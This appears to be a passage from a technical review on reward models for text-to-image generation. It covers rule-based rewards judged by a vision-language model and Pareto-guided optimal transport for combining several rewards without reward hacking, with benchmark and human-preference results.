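On the image-generation part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the rules reached 62.5% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3 and 59.8% for UnifiedReward. On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 reached 74.0% and the rules 63.9%. The method also depends on more preference data than the 256 comparisons, because an existing reward model helped to select those pairs.

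Training results also favoured the rules. Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and tested it on short prompts from UniGenBench++, a later version of Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The score rose from 61.0 to 62.7 with rules learned from HPSv3's data, but fell to 58.8 with HPSv3 itself. Thirty people also chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts, and 44.8% of their votes went to the generator trained on the rules, compared with 25% expected by chance. Kao and colleagues calculated a margin of error of 4 points by treating all 600 votes as independent. The margin would be about 22 points if participants had agreed completely on every prompt.

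Scoring an image against the rules takes 20 calls to the judge, so a training round with 48 prompts and 24 images per prompt takes about 23,000 calls. Kao and colleagues estimate that this method uses about 20 times as much computation per image as an ordinary reward model based on a vision-language model. The judge can also misread an image even when the rule is clear, and a fault that no rule mentions does not lower the reward.

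### Several rewards at once

Adding rewards together requires deciding how much of one to give up for another, because raising one can lower others. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator only on the CLIP score. That score rose by 7.3% in 400 steps, while HPS fell by 2.8% and another preference score, HP, fell by 4.4%.

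They argue that hacking also comes from setting the same target for every prompt. Across 20 prompts with 50 images each, the highest reward varied considerably by prompt. The usual loss is a constant target minus the weighted sum of rewards. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so it can't cause hacking. The problem is that the loss keeps pushing the score up after an image is as good as its prompt allows, when an exploit may be the only way to gain more.

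The method sets a separate target for each prompt. Before training, the generator makes a set of images, and several reward models score them. One image beats another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The images that no other image beats form the *Pareto frontier*. Suppose two rewards give three images the scores (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). Each of the first two scores higher than the other on one reward, and both beat the third, so the first two form the frontier. Training then moves the scores of beaten images towards the frontier. *Optimal transport*, a method for matching two sets of points with the least total movement, determines which image moves towards which target.

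The generator can reach the target scores without finding a new exploit because it has already produced images with those scores. CORE set a similar limit in its video training by no longer pushing for a higher score once a generated clip scored as high as a real one. However, the frontier does not filter out scoring errors. A glossy image with an inflated 0.95 on one reward and 0.3 on the other would become a target, because none of the three images in the example beats it.

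Ba and colleagues use fixed frontiers when some of the rewards are weak predictors of human choices. GPT-4o checks for early signs of deterioration, and if it finds them, the system drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Training then continues with the stronger rewards and builds new frontiers from the generator's latest images. This allows further improvement but removes the fixed limit, so the targets could shift toward a fault that all the remaining rewards score too highly.

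The paper also proposes two measures. The *joint domination rate* is the share of images that beat the baseline's on every reward, and the *joint collapse rate* is the share that lose on every reward. Unlike an average, these rates can't rise just because of huge gains on one reward. Ba and colleagues report joint domination rates of 48.0% for two rewards and 17.1% for four. If nothing had changed and the rewards were independent, chance would give 25% and 6%, and related rewards would give more. They also found that people preferred their method's images in nearly 80% of comparisons. Like any held-out score, though, the rates miss faults that all the reward models share.
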